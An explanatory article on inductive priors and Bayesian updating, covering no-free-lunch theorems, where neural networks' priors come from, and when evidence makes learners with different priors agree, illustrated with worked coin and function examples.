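# Inductive priors in advanced AI systems and how evidence changes them

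## What a prior is and why every learner needs one

An inductive prior is the set of expectations a learning system has before it sees the data in question. It includes how likely the system considers each way its environment might be. Statisticians usually write their priors down as probability distributions, but builders of modern AI systems mostly do not. Their systems are neural networks, which use large collections of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A network's expectations arise indirectly from its design, its training method and its training data.

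Data alone never determines what will happen in cases nobody has observed. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century about tomorrow's sunrise, and philosophers still call it the problem of induction. The problem has a practical form in AI, where two systems can take in the same data and make different predictions because they started from different expectations. More data does not always bring the predictions together.

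### Bayes' rule

A learner is any procedure that takes in observations and puts out predictions, whether a person, a spam filter or a language model. The environment is whatever produces the observations. A hypothesis is one candidate description of the environment, definite enough to assign a probability to everything the learner might observe. The prior gives each hypothesis a weight before the data come in, and the weights sum to one. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the data that did come in. The posterior is the new set of weights, and Bayes' rule is the recipe for computing it:

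P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(d | h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and the sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses, so the new weights again add up to one.

A coin is either fair or loaded to land heads three times in four. A learner starts with 0.9 on "fair" and 0.1 on "loaded", then sees four heads in a row. The likelihoods are (1/2)^4 = 16/256 and (3/4)^4 = 81/256. Multiplying by the prior gives 14.4/256 and 8.1/256, and dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of 0.64 on fair and 0.36 on loaded. A second learner who began at even odds ends up with about 0.16 on fair and 0.84 on loaded. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same four tosses, but the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 59 per cent and the second at 71 per cent. The rule also works one observation at a time. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes this as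 adjusting a pool of predictors: after each outcome, the learner multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights.

Neither learner considered a coin with two heads. That hypothesis had a prior weight of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero, so its weight would stay at zero even after a thousand heads in a row. The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives nonzero weight. Leaving a hypothesis out of the support can be useful. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a learner that assumes from the start that some statement B is false. If B is true, the result is an "absurdly stubborn set of beliefs". If B is false, the assumption helps, because the probability that B would have taken up is free for other plausible statements.

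### Bias, hypothesis class and goal

Inductive bias is a broader concept than a prior. Gordon and desJardins start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". A prior expresses such a basis in probabilities, but a rule that doesn't mention probabilities, such as "take the first formula that fits", is also a bias.

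Nor is a bias the same as a hypothesis class, the set of functions a learner can represent at all. Restricting the class is one way to bias a learner, and the alternative is to keep a large class and prefer some members of it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second kind a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with curve fitting. A learner that can only draw parabolas has a hard limit. A learner that can draw any polynomial of order 15 has almost none, and on a few points it will usually overfit, matching the points and missing the pattern. Wilson keeps the large polynomial but adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

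loss = −log P(data | w) + Σ γ^j × w_j²,  with γ > 1

Here w_j is the coefficient on x^j, so the penalty grows with the order of the term. If the points lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the line has the smallest penalty. In Wilson's comparison on three test problems, the penalised polynomial matched or beat both the parabola and the unpenalised polynomial at every size of training set. The penalty is equivalent to a prior. Up to a constant, γ^j × w_j² is minus the logarithm of a bell curve centred on zero, narrower for each higher order, and minimising the loss picks the coefficients with the highest posterior density.

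Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, distinguish a model's support, which is the range of data sets it can produce, from its bias, which is how it distributes weight among them. A straight-line model has narrow support, so on curved data its posterior becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. A very large network without any structure suited to images has wide support but spreads its weight so evenly that it learns images slowly. For large language models, bias appears to matter more than support. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate over language models and linguistics, emphasizes the hard limits on what such networks can represent less than the soft constraints within those limits. It cites a 2024 experiment in which every "impossible" variant of English, altered to break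 the patterns of human languages, proved harder to learn than English. The variants were within the models' support but had less weight.

A prior also differs from a value or goal. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, uses a formalism that separates the distribution over true environments, the likelihood, the learning algorithm, and the loss function, which specifies how bad each error is. Only the loss function concerns what anyone wants. But different beliefs and losses can produce the same behaviour, so an observer may not be able to tell them apart. Suppose a smoke alarm detects a whiff of smoke and puts the chance of fire at 1 in 100, and a missed fire is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. It should ring, since 0.01 × 1,000 is far more than 0.99 × 1. Another alarm, for which both errors are equally bad, rings at the same whiff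 because it puts the chance of fire above one half. Evidence that such whiffs rarely mean fire would silence the second alarm long before the first.

### No free lunch

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that even a careful learner cannot rely on data alone, without a bias. Suppose an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. There are 19^19 such functions, because each of the 19 inputs can have any of 19 outputs. The learner observes that input 4 gives 4, input 8 gives 8 and input 11 gives 11, and must predict the output for input 0.

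Three rows are now settled and 16 are open, so 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the data perfectly. Of these, 19^15, about 15 quintillion, give the answer 7 for input 0, because fixing that answer leaves 15 rows open. The same number give each of the other 18 answers. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observed rows, k^(n−m) functions remain, and k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible answer at any unseen input. This is the simplest of a family of "no-free-lunch" theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s.

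A learner with a uniform prior, one that gives all 19^19 functions the same weight, therefore learns nothing about unseen inputs. Every function that fits the data has likelihood 1 and every other function has likelihood 0, so the posterior is uniform over the 19^16 that remain. The probability that input 0 gives 0 is 19^15 / 19^16 = 1/19, the same as before the data arrived. Even after fifteen more observations, which could leave only one input unseen, each of the 19 possible outputs for that input would still have probability 1/19. Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), give the everyday example that after a thousand years of blue skies, a uniform prior over sky colours makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

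Most people would answer 0, because the function seems to return its input. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits the three observations, and it gives 9 at input 0. Comparing the sizes of the families the two formulas come from doesn't give a neutral reason to prefer the first. The first is one of only 361 straight lines and the second is one of 130,321 cubics, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the second also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That family looks contrived, but this impression is itself a bias that doesn't come from the data.

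Two learners with different priors can see the same data and be confident of different answers. Suppose one learner puts half its prior weight on the 361 straight lines, in equal shares, and spreads the other half evenly over all 19^19 functions. Only one straight line passes through the three points, so the first half contributes 1/2 × 1/361 to the sum in Bayes' rule. Only one in 19^3 = 6,859 of all the functions fits the data, so the second half contributes 1/2 × 1/6,859. The first contribution is 19 times the second, which makes the learner just over 95 per cent sure that input 0 gives 0. By the same arithmetic, a second learner that uses the contrived family instead of the straight lines is just over 95 per cent sure that the answer is 9.

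Now suppose input 0 gives 0. This rules out the second learner's whole favoured family and leaves only the uniform half of its prior, so from then on it predicts at chance. The true function was in the prior's support the whole time, but with too little weight to affect the predictions noticeably. Wilson and Izmailov describe the same failure in general terms, noting that a model can contain the truth and still not converge on it efficiently if its weight is spread too evenly.

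Testing on held-out data does not solve the problem either. A learner could keep drawing functions at random from those that fit the training data until one also matches two held-out rows. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this function is still random on every row outside the training and test data.

Wolpert drew a stronger conclusion from his own theorems, that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. This gives eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each morning from the ones before. Every rule is right all three times in exactly one history, wrong all three times in exactly one, and somewhere between in the other six, for an average error of one half. They object, as others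 had before them, that counting all eight histories equally amounts to assuming that past mornings carry no information about future ones. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that all methods do equally badly.

Wolpert replies that the theorems do not assume the world is uniform. Saying only that the real distribution over environments is uneven gives no reason to choose one learner over another, because it leaves open which environments are more likely. He adds that the algorithms tie again if one averages over all possible priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already answered an earlier form of this argument by observing that a uniform average over priors needs a defence just as much as a uniform average over functions. Their answer seems stronger. But Wolpert's first point stands, and so does a weaker theorem that needs no averaging: for any learner that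 maps data to conclusions, there is an environment in which it does badly while some other learner does well.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues take a more relaxed view of these theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They argue that a learner doesn't need to succeed on problems nobody has, so the theorems' practical force depends on how well the learner's bias matches the problems the world contains. This is right as far as it goes, and it implies that a learner must have some bias.

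The theorems can also seem to clash with learning theory, the branch of mathematics that proves guarantees for learning methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the clash by pointing out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, and that the guarantees hold relative to the model. One of the bounds Wilson uses makes the dependence visible. For n independent examples, an error rate between 0 and 1, and a prior P chosen before seeing the data, the following holds for every hypothesis h with probability at least 1 − δ:

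true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ]

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis with prior weight 2^−100 has a true error at most 6 percentage points above its training error. For a hypothesis with prior weight 2^−10,000, the margin is 59 points, which is too large to be useful. So the learner gets a useful bound only if some hypothesis that it weighted heavily in advance also fits the data, and the theorem does not guarantee that one will.

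### Learning to learn

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that bias cannot first come from experience. Engineers draw on experience when they keep the methods that worked on earlier problems, and so do researchers when they train systems on many tasks so that they pick up new ones faster, which is called meta-learning. Suppose, generously, that each past problem ends with the learner seeing the entire 19-row table. There are 19^19 possible tables, so we can number them and treat a series of N problems as a table with N rows, each containing one of those numbers. The earlier count then applies unchanged. Even if the function returned its input in all of the first thousand problems, as many possible series continue with that function as with any other. A learner that expects the next problem to resemble the first thousand therefore already has a bias about series of problems.

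They make the same argument about evolution, using an infinite population of creatures that are each wired to compute one of the 19^19 functions. Each day the creatures receive a new input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, the survival rate on day four is still 1 in 19, no better than chance. Selection corresponds to Bayes' rule, and the original population corresponds to the prior. They argue that real evolution got further because chemistry did not start from an even spread, since molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones.

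The philosopher Gerhard Schurz disagrees about how much follows. He defends meta-induction, which means following whichever prediction methods have done best so far, and in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) he insists that it is not tied to any particular prior. Wolpert accepts that there is a guaranteed limit on how far such a strategy can fall behind the best method in a given pool, whatever sequence of events occurs. But if every method in the pool predicts at chance, the strategy may do no better, and someone has to choose the pool. Schurz has a good reason to follow successful methods where they exist, but not a reason to expect that any will succeed.

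According to Sterkenburg, most Bayesian philosophers think a prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. The best-known attempt to find a better-justified prior is Ray Solomonoff's proposal from the 1960s, which gives more weight to computable hypotheses with shorter programs.

### Where an AI system's starting point comes from

An AI system's inductive bias comes from several sources. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the architecture, initial weights, optimisation algorithm, training procedure, early-stopping rule, complexity penalties and loss function. In a present-day language model, the bias also comes from the pretraining data (the broad text used in the first, large-scale stage of training), later training and the prompt.

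| Point of entry | What it does to the system's expectations |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Determines which functions the network can compute, and how easily |
| Initialisation | Sets the random distribution of weights from which training starts |
| Optimiser and training procedure | Select one of the many weight settings that fit the training data |
| Pretraining data | Move the weights to where every later task begins |
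| Later training | Shifts the weights again, through chosen examples or feedback on the model's answers |
| Prompt | Changes predictions for the text that follows, while the weights stay as they are |

A prior is easiest to identify when it comes from the architecture. Goyal and Bengio's *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists common components with the assumption each one builds in. Convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Using many layers reflects the assumption that complicated functions are compositions of simpler ones. Attention, which lets each element of an input draw on the others, does not by itself take their order into account.

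Whether the items in the lower rows of the table count as priors depends on what one treats as the data. Pretrained weights are learned, so they resemble a posterior relative to the pretraining text, but they are the model's starting point for a later prompt. Ebtekar and colleagues treat them as background information available before the new data. They also observe that even well-chosen training data do not determine behaviour on unseen inputs, as the counting argument implies. When a network trained on artificial data does well on new inputs, its success must therefore be partly due to the factors in the rows above. Later training on feedback about a model's answers can change its goals as well as its expectations, and, as with the two smoke alarms, its behaviour may not show which has changed.

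A neural network stores no probabilities for hypotheses, but Wilson and Izmailov give an exact definition of its prior. If the network's weights are drawn at random many times from the distribution used for initialisation, a function's prior probability is the share of draws in which the network computes that function. For example, a single artificial neuron might multiply each of two yes-or-no inputs by a weight, add the results, and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. There are 16 functions of two such inputs, and the neuron can compute 14 of them. It cannot compute "exactly one of the two" or its opposite, so these have a prior probability of zero whatever the distribution of the weights. The other 14 share the probability, though not necessarily equally. In large networks the shares are extremely unequal and favour simple functions, according to *Deep learning generalizes because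 the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018).

This prior describes the network, but ordinary training does not update it by Bayes' rule. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the errors are small and keeps the one setting it reaches, whereas a Bayesian would average over all settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov regard ordinary training as a crude approximation to this average. The approximation is cruder when many different functions fit the data, because the optimiser's choice among them adds a bias that the random draws do not capture.

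A language model also has a prior in a second, more direct sense, because it outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so the model defines a prior over all the text it could be given. Its predictions after a prompt are this prior conditioned on the prompt. Many different mixtures of hypotheses would yield the same predictions, so the predictions do not establish that the network contains a list of weighted hypotheses. Some researchers argue that models adapt to a prompt in a way that resembles Bayesian inference over such a mixture, but only experiments on the models can test this claim.

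## When evidence makes different priors agree

Two learners that start from different priors can end up making the same predictions about the future if they observe the same events for long enough. This convergence is called the merging of opinions, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about it in 1962. Bayesians often cite the theorem when critics complain that priors are subjective, but it is not enough to show that people can start from any priors they like and evidence will remove their differences.

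### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Averaging the predictions of a learner's hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities, gives a single probability for every possible event. The result is called a probability measure over infinite sequences of observations. Let P and Q be the measures of two learners. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Any event with positive probability under Q must then have positive probability under P, but the two probabilities can differ greatly.

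QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open-source economics project, measures the disagreement after n observations by the largest gap between the two learners' probabilities for any event A:

d_n = sup_A | P(A | x₁, …, x_n) − Q(A | x₁, …, x_n) |

The events include statements about the next observation and about the whole infinite future, such as "the long-run share of heads will be above one third". The theorem is that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d_n tends to zero with probability one under Q.

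This guarantee runs in one direction. Suppose the earlier coin is either fair or loaded, and learner Q is certain that it is fair, while learner P assigns probability 0.9 to fair and 0.1 to loaded. P rules out nothing that Q allows, so Q is certain that P's predictions will approach its own. But P sees a 10 per cent chance that the coin is loaded, and in that case Q will go on expecting half heads forever. Both learners are certain of eventual agreement only if each learner's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's.

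The proof follows the ratio Z_n = Q(x₁, …, x_n) / P(x₁, …, x_n), which measures how well Q has predicted the data so far compared with P. Under P, the expected value of the next ratio always equals the current one, and a nonnegative quantity with this property eventually converges. Absolute continuity ensures that, according to Q, the limit is finite and above zero. QuantEcon then shows that d_n equals the distance P expects between the current ratio and its limit, divided by 2Z_n. As that expected distance shrinks to zero, so does d_n, and the two learners' probabilities for future events converge.

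P meets the condition if it is a mixture that gives Q any positive weight. Sterkenburg uses this to show that a learner with a countable list of hypotheses, each with nonzero weight, converges on the right predictions if one of them is true. The universal prior is a mixture of this kind over computable hypotheses. The condition is also close to necessary. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) prove that if P gives every finite history a positive probability and merges with Q, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

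Absolute continuity is a demanding condition because it also covers events that depend on the entire infinite sequence of observations. In one of QuantEcon's examples, a learner expects every observation to come from a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Another expects the m-th observation to come from the same curve centred on 2/√m. Their forecasts for single observations become practically identical, yet d_n stays at 1. By a 1948 theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, learners of this type merge only if the squared differences between their centres have a finite sum, and here the sum is 4 + 4/2 + 4/3 + …, which grows without limit. If the second learner's centres were at 2/m, the sum would be finite and the learners would merge.

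Joseph Doob proved a companion result in 1949 about the hypotheses themselves. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, presents it for independent observations whose distribution depends on an unknown parameter. If no two values of the parameter give the same distribution, the posterior concentrates around the true value with probability one, except for a set of true values to which the prior gives probability zero. Liang warns that this exception matters more than it may seem. A learner that is certain the parameter is 0 will never learn any other value, but the theorem still holds because all the other values together have prior probability zero.

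### A coin that lands heads three times in ten

A Beta(a, b) prior spreads its weight over all rates of heads between 0 and 1. After k heads in n tosses, its estimate of the rate (the posterior mean) is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

so the prior works like a record of a heads and b tails from earlier tosses. Consider three learners watching a coin whose true rate is 0.3. The open learner has a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats all rates alike. The stubborn learner has a Beta(50,2) prior and expects heads nearly every time. The confined learner treats all rates above 0.5 alike and rules out everything below.

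| Tosses | Heads | Open learner | Stubborn learner | Confined learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.501 |

The stubborn learner converges on the truth slowly. If heads keep coming up exactly 30 per cent of the time, its error after n tosses is 34.4 / (52 + n), so it needs about 3,400 tosses to come within one percentage point. The confined learner never converges on the truth, because its posterior concentrates at the 0.5 boundary. After 100 tosses, though, its estimate is closer to the truth than the stubborn learner's, so comparing the estimates at a single point isn't enough to tell which learner will succeed.

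The open and stubborn learners have mutually absolutely continuous measures, so each is sure that their beliefs will merge. The theorem does not cover this coin, however, because both learners give probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.3. Their priors spread weight over a continuum of rates, which leaves none for any single rate. As QuantEcon explains, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers this case. It shows that with a fixed rate, both posteriors approach the same narrow bell curve around the observed share.

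Neither learner's forecast of the entire future ever merges with the truth, because the true measure gives probability one to a long-run share that both learners give probability zero. Their forecasts of the next toss do converge on 0.3, which is what most users of a forecast want. Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the near future and requires a weaker condition.

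The choice of measure also affects how long agreement takes. After 1,000 tosses, the open and stubborn learners differ by only three percentage points on the probability that the next toss is heads. But the open learner gives a probability of about 13 per cent that the long-run share of heads will exceed 0.3165, while the stubborn learner gives about 87 per cent. By the same bell-curve approximation, their largest disagreement about the future takes roughly 90,000 tosses to fall to ten percentage points.

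### The argument that priors wash out

Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe the Bayesian defence: initial subjectivity matters only for a while, because sufficiently similar priors reach consensus on a growing stream of shared evidence. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives a looser version, on which all rational people who are not too opinionated will agree, given enough common data. Spelled out, the argument has five conditions:

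1. Each learner's prior has the truth in its support.
2. The learners read the evidence with the same likelihoods.
3. The data that arrive can tell the rival hypotheses apart.
4. There is enough of it.
5. Each learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

According to the argument, if all five conditions hold, the learners end up agreeing with each other and with the truth, whatever priors they began with. Each condition can fail on its own, and the one about support is too weak as stated.

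### Support

The truth lies outside the confined learner's support. In 1966 Robert Berk proved that the posterior of such a learner concentrates on the hypotheses in the support with the smallest divergence from the truth. A hypothesis's divergence is its average extra log loss compared with the truth, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

In Liang's example, a signal takes the value *a* two-thirds of the time. The learner considers only two hypotheses, that the rate is 4/5 and that it is 1/2, and starts at even odds. In natural logarithms, the divergence from the true rate is about 0.049 for 4/5 and 0.057 for 1/2, so the learner drifts towards 4/5 as observations accumulate. After 1,000 typical signals, the odds are about 2,700 to 1 in favour of 4/5, even though anyone could reject that rate by counting the signals. A second learner that began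 at 500 to 1 against 4/5 would by then favour it too, so the two would agree on a wrong hypothesis.

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so it does not detect when none of them fits the data. Liang describes a learner that is sure a signal matches the hidden state at a known rate, say 60 per cent of the time, and then sees only a's. The learner becomes ever more certain that the state is A and that 60 per cent of future signals will be a's, even though every signal so far has been an a.

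Including the truth in the prior's support does not always ensure that the posterior converges on it. When hypotheses form a continuum, as the coin's rates do, an individual hypothesis usually has no weight. Statisticians therefore count a hypothesis as in the support if every neighbourhood around it has some weight. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that, under this definition, a posterior can still settle on a falsehood when observations can take infinitely many values. In 1986 he and Persi Diaconis found the same failure in an ordinary-looking problem. According to QuantEcon's summary, the task is to estimate a fixed quantity from noisy measurements, using a standard flexible prior over the unknown distribution of the errors, and the posterior can miss the true value even when it lies in the prior's support.

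A made-up example shows how this can happen. A machine tosses a fair coin until the first head and reports the number of tosses, so the number j has probability 1/2^j. A learner puts half its prior weight on the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads two times in three. It spreads the other half over an infinite series of near-copies of the truth. The copy with cap k keeps the true proportions among numbers up to k and gives larger numbers probability zero. Numbers above k turn up on average only once in 2^k reports, so copies with large k are almost exactly right, and the prior has weight arbitrarily close to the truth.

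Now let the weight of the copy with cap k be proportional to e^(−4^k), which shrinks extremely fast. In 1,000 reports the largest number is usually 10 or more, which eliminates every copy with a lower cap. The surviving copies started with a combined weight below e^(−1,000,000). The reports are only about e^118 times less probable under the false hypothesis than under the truth, so the false hypothesis still far outweighs the surviving copies. More data make this worse, because each new largest number eliminates more copies and leaves only those with far less weight, and the learner ends up certain of the false hypothesis.

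Every copy gives nearly the same probability as the truth to any event. But each also gives zero probability to some observation that will eventually occur, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. For independent observations, the posterior converges if, for every margin above zero, the prior gives positive weight to hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is below that margin. The condition on support must therefore measure closeness to the truth by divergence. For a coin with a rate strictly between 0 and 1, any prior that gives weight to every interval of rates meets this requirement. Priors over very flexible models may not, even if they are broad.

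### Likelihoods

Two learners with identical priors can draw opposite conclusions from the same data if they disagree about how the data were produced. Liang gives an exercise in which a biased news source reports findings about a claim. Each finding has a three in four chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a one in four chance if it is false. The source reports favourable findings accurately but misreports some unfavourable ones as favourable.

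Suppose 75 per cent of findings favour a claim if it is true and 25 per cent if it is false. The claim is false, and a source reports 80 per cent of the unfavourable findings as favourable, so 85 per cent of its reports are favourable. A learner who knows the 80 per cent figure expects 95 per cent favourable reports if the claim is true and 85 per cent if it is false, and correctly concludes that it is false. Another learner knows the source is biased but assumes it misreports only 50 per cent of unfavourable findings. This learner expects 87.5 per cent favourable reports if the claim is true and 62.5 per cent if it is false, and becomes certain that it is true. A learner who assumes 50 per cent makes this mistake whenever the real share is above about 69 per cent. Because the learner corrects for the bias by too little, further reports from the same source strengthen the error.

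Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2015 that even a small amount of uncertainty about the source can prevent agreement. Liang works through a version of their example in which a claim is true or false and each report is correct at some unknown rate. One learner is nearly sure that this rate is between 0.65 and 0.75, and another that it is between 0.85 and 0.95. Both spread the remaining one per cent of their weight evenly over all rates from 0 to 1.

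In the long run, 70 per cent of the reports endorse the claim. Either the claim is true and the reports are right 70 per cent of the time, or it is false and they are right 30 per cent of the time. The learner who expected a rate around 0.7 finds the first explanation about 990 times as plausible as the second, and goes from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent confidence in the claim. The learner who expected a rate around 0.9 finds the two explanations equally implausible, so if it started at 20 per cent confidence, it stays there however many reports arrive.

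The two learners' measures are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and, as Liang notes, their predictions of future reports merge. Both expect 70 per cent of the next hundred reports to endorse the claim, but they still disagree about whether it is true. The second learner's doubts need not be evenly split. A learner who found a rate of 0.7 a hundred times as plausible as 0.3 would move from 20 to 96 per cent confidence in the claim and stop there, because even endless reports provide limited evidence about the claim when the learner is unsure how reliable they are.

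### Data that discriminate

That disagreement persists because two explanations give every possible set of reports the same probability. Doob's theorem assumes that such cases don't occur. The same problem arises when hypotheses differ only in their predictions about cases that never come up.

An example is the pair of learners who had seen a function's outputs for inputs 4, 8 and 11 and were each 95 per cent sure of a different output for input 0. If the only inputs anyone ever tries are 4, 8 and 11, a million further answers will leave both at 95 per cent, because every remaining hypothesis fits those answers equally well. The merging theorem still holds, since the learners agree completely about the data they will see, but a decision may depend on the output for input 0, where they disagree. When an agent's actions determine what it sees, its prior can prevent it from seeing the informative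 cases.

The number of observations is therefore a poor measure of how much a learner could have learned. For example, a million observations of input 4 can't settle a question that one observation of input 0 would.

### How much is enough

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not limit how long agreement can take. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior watching 80 coins, whose rates of heads were drawn at random from the sceptic's prior. The average value of d_n was 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000. The two converged most slowly on coins that landed heads less than four times in a thousand. The optimist's prior puts very little weight on such rates, so the optimist needed many more tosses to give them substantial weight.

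Opinions can still merge under less strict measures of disagreement, even when the classical theorem does not apply. *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures* (Catalano and Lavenant, 2025) studies the Dirichlet process, a common prior over entire distributions. Two Dirichlet processes with different total strengths are not absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so they fall outside the theorem. The paper proves that, under a less strict distance, their posteriors still merge at a rate proportional to 1/n, whatever process generates the data. In typical problems, learners approach the truth no faster than 1/√n, so two systems can agree well before they are accurate, and their agreement may simply reflect having seen the same limited sample.

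Disagreement can also grow before it shrinks. The open and stubborn learners' estimates were 0.46 apart at the start and 0.52 apart after ten tosses, because the open learner moved quickly and the stubborn one hardly moved. Two learners can even start with the same estimate and move apart. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both start at 0.5, but on a coin with a rate of 0.3 the gap between them grows to 0.15 after about 14 tosses, then falls to 0.02 by toss 1,000. Catalano and Lavenant prove the same for Dirichlet processes with the same initial guess and different degrees of confidence in it.

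Disagreement can also grow without bad luck, and QuantEcon constructs a case in which both learners should expect it to. P gives each of five possible states probability 0.2, while Q gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event is 0.2. An observation then reveals whether the state is among the first two or the last three. If it is among the first two, P gives each a probability of 0.5 and Q is certain of the second, so the gap is 0.5. If it is among the last three, the gap is 1/6. The expected gap is 0.30 according to P and 0.23 according to Q, so both expect the observation to increase their disagreement. A second observation reveals the state and ends the disagreement. Rising disagreement between two systems is thus poor evidence that they will never agree.

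### Updating

For the coin, Bayes' rule moves the estimate towards each new toss by a fraction 1/(a + b + n + 1) of the distance, where n is the number of tosses already seen. For the open learner, these fractions are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. They shrink slowly enough that the influence of the starting point eventually disappears.

If a learner moved its estimate 1/2 of the way toward the first toss, 1/4 of the way toward the second, 1/8 toward the third and so on, the weight on its original estimate would never fall below about 0.29, the product of the shares kept at each step. Two such learners that started at 0.50 and 0.96 would always stay at least 13 percentage points apart, even though they see the same endless data and neither rules anything out. Moving a fixed fraction each time, such as one tenth, erases the starting point and brings the two learners together, but their shared estimate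 keeps jumping with the latest tosses and never settles on 0.3.

Ordinary neural network training is not Bayesian updating, so none of these theorems applies to it directly. Training may still behave similarly, but showing this requires experiments or separate mathematics.

### Must a Bayesian expect to learn the truth?

Bayesian learners tend to expect evidence to prove them right. Liang presents a theorem by Navin Kartik, Frances Lee and Wing Suen about two people, Ann and Bob, who have different priors and see signals whose higher readings always point to higher values of the quantity they are estimating. Ann expects that a more informative experiment will, on average, bring Bob's estimate closer to her present one. Bob expects it to bring Ann's closer to his, though at most one of them can be right.

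Convergence theorems such as Doob's imply that a Bayesian must be certain, before seeing any evidence, that their opinions will converge to the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) objects that this makes a kind of arrogance rationally compulsory. "Orgulity" is an old word for pride.

In one of Belot's cases, an agent sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and judges whether the number is rational, which means that its digits eventually repeat. An adversary who chooses the digits can always make the agent fail. The adversary shows zeros until the agent's probability for "rational" exceeds 0.9, then the digits of an irrational number until the probability drops below 0.1, then zeros again, and so on. If every stage ends, the agent's opinion swings back and forth forever. If some stage never ends, the agent never becomes confident of the right answer. The agent must give probability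 zero to the set of sequences on which it fails, which Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart call its failure set in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019).

The failure set can still be large in another sense. *Pride and Probability* stresses that Belot uses a topological notion of typicality, which does not depend on anyone's probabilities. Roughly, a set of sequences is typical in this sense if an adversary who can intervene repeatedly can always steer the sequence into it, whatever happens between interventions. For some problems, failure is typical in this sense, yet the agent must be certain of success.

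Jessi Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the topological standard defeats itself. By that standard, the share of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses never converges. Anyone who tried to match their probabilities to this would have to hold extreme, and therefore immodest, opinions about long-run frequencies. They propose that modesty means being responsive to new evidence, and use the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to explain how evidence can settle disputes between investigators. Nielsen and Stewart think this answers a stronger claim than Belot made, since he need only hold that a theory of rationality should permit agents to take topologically typical failures seriously, not that agents are obliged to.

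The philosopher Simon Huttegger answered Belot in 2015 by considering large but finite samples instead of the infinite limit. For any margin of error, the theorem implies that there is some number of observations after which the agent assigns a high probability to being within that margin of the truth. The agent can still give failure at that stage a positive probability. This makes the required attitude look more like ordinary confidence, but it doesn't remove the certainty about the limit that Belot criticized.

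In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) traces the problem to countable additivity, an assumption of the theorems. It requires that when a possibility divides into an infinite list of separate cases, its probability is the sum of the cases' probabilities. Some Bayesians accept this only for finite lists. They can allow, for instance, a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each ticket has probability zero but some ticket is certain to win. Elga argues that these Bayesians are free to doubt that they will converge, so Belot's charge does not apply to them. Nielsen and Stewart develop the same line of reply.

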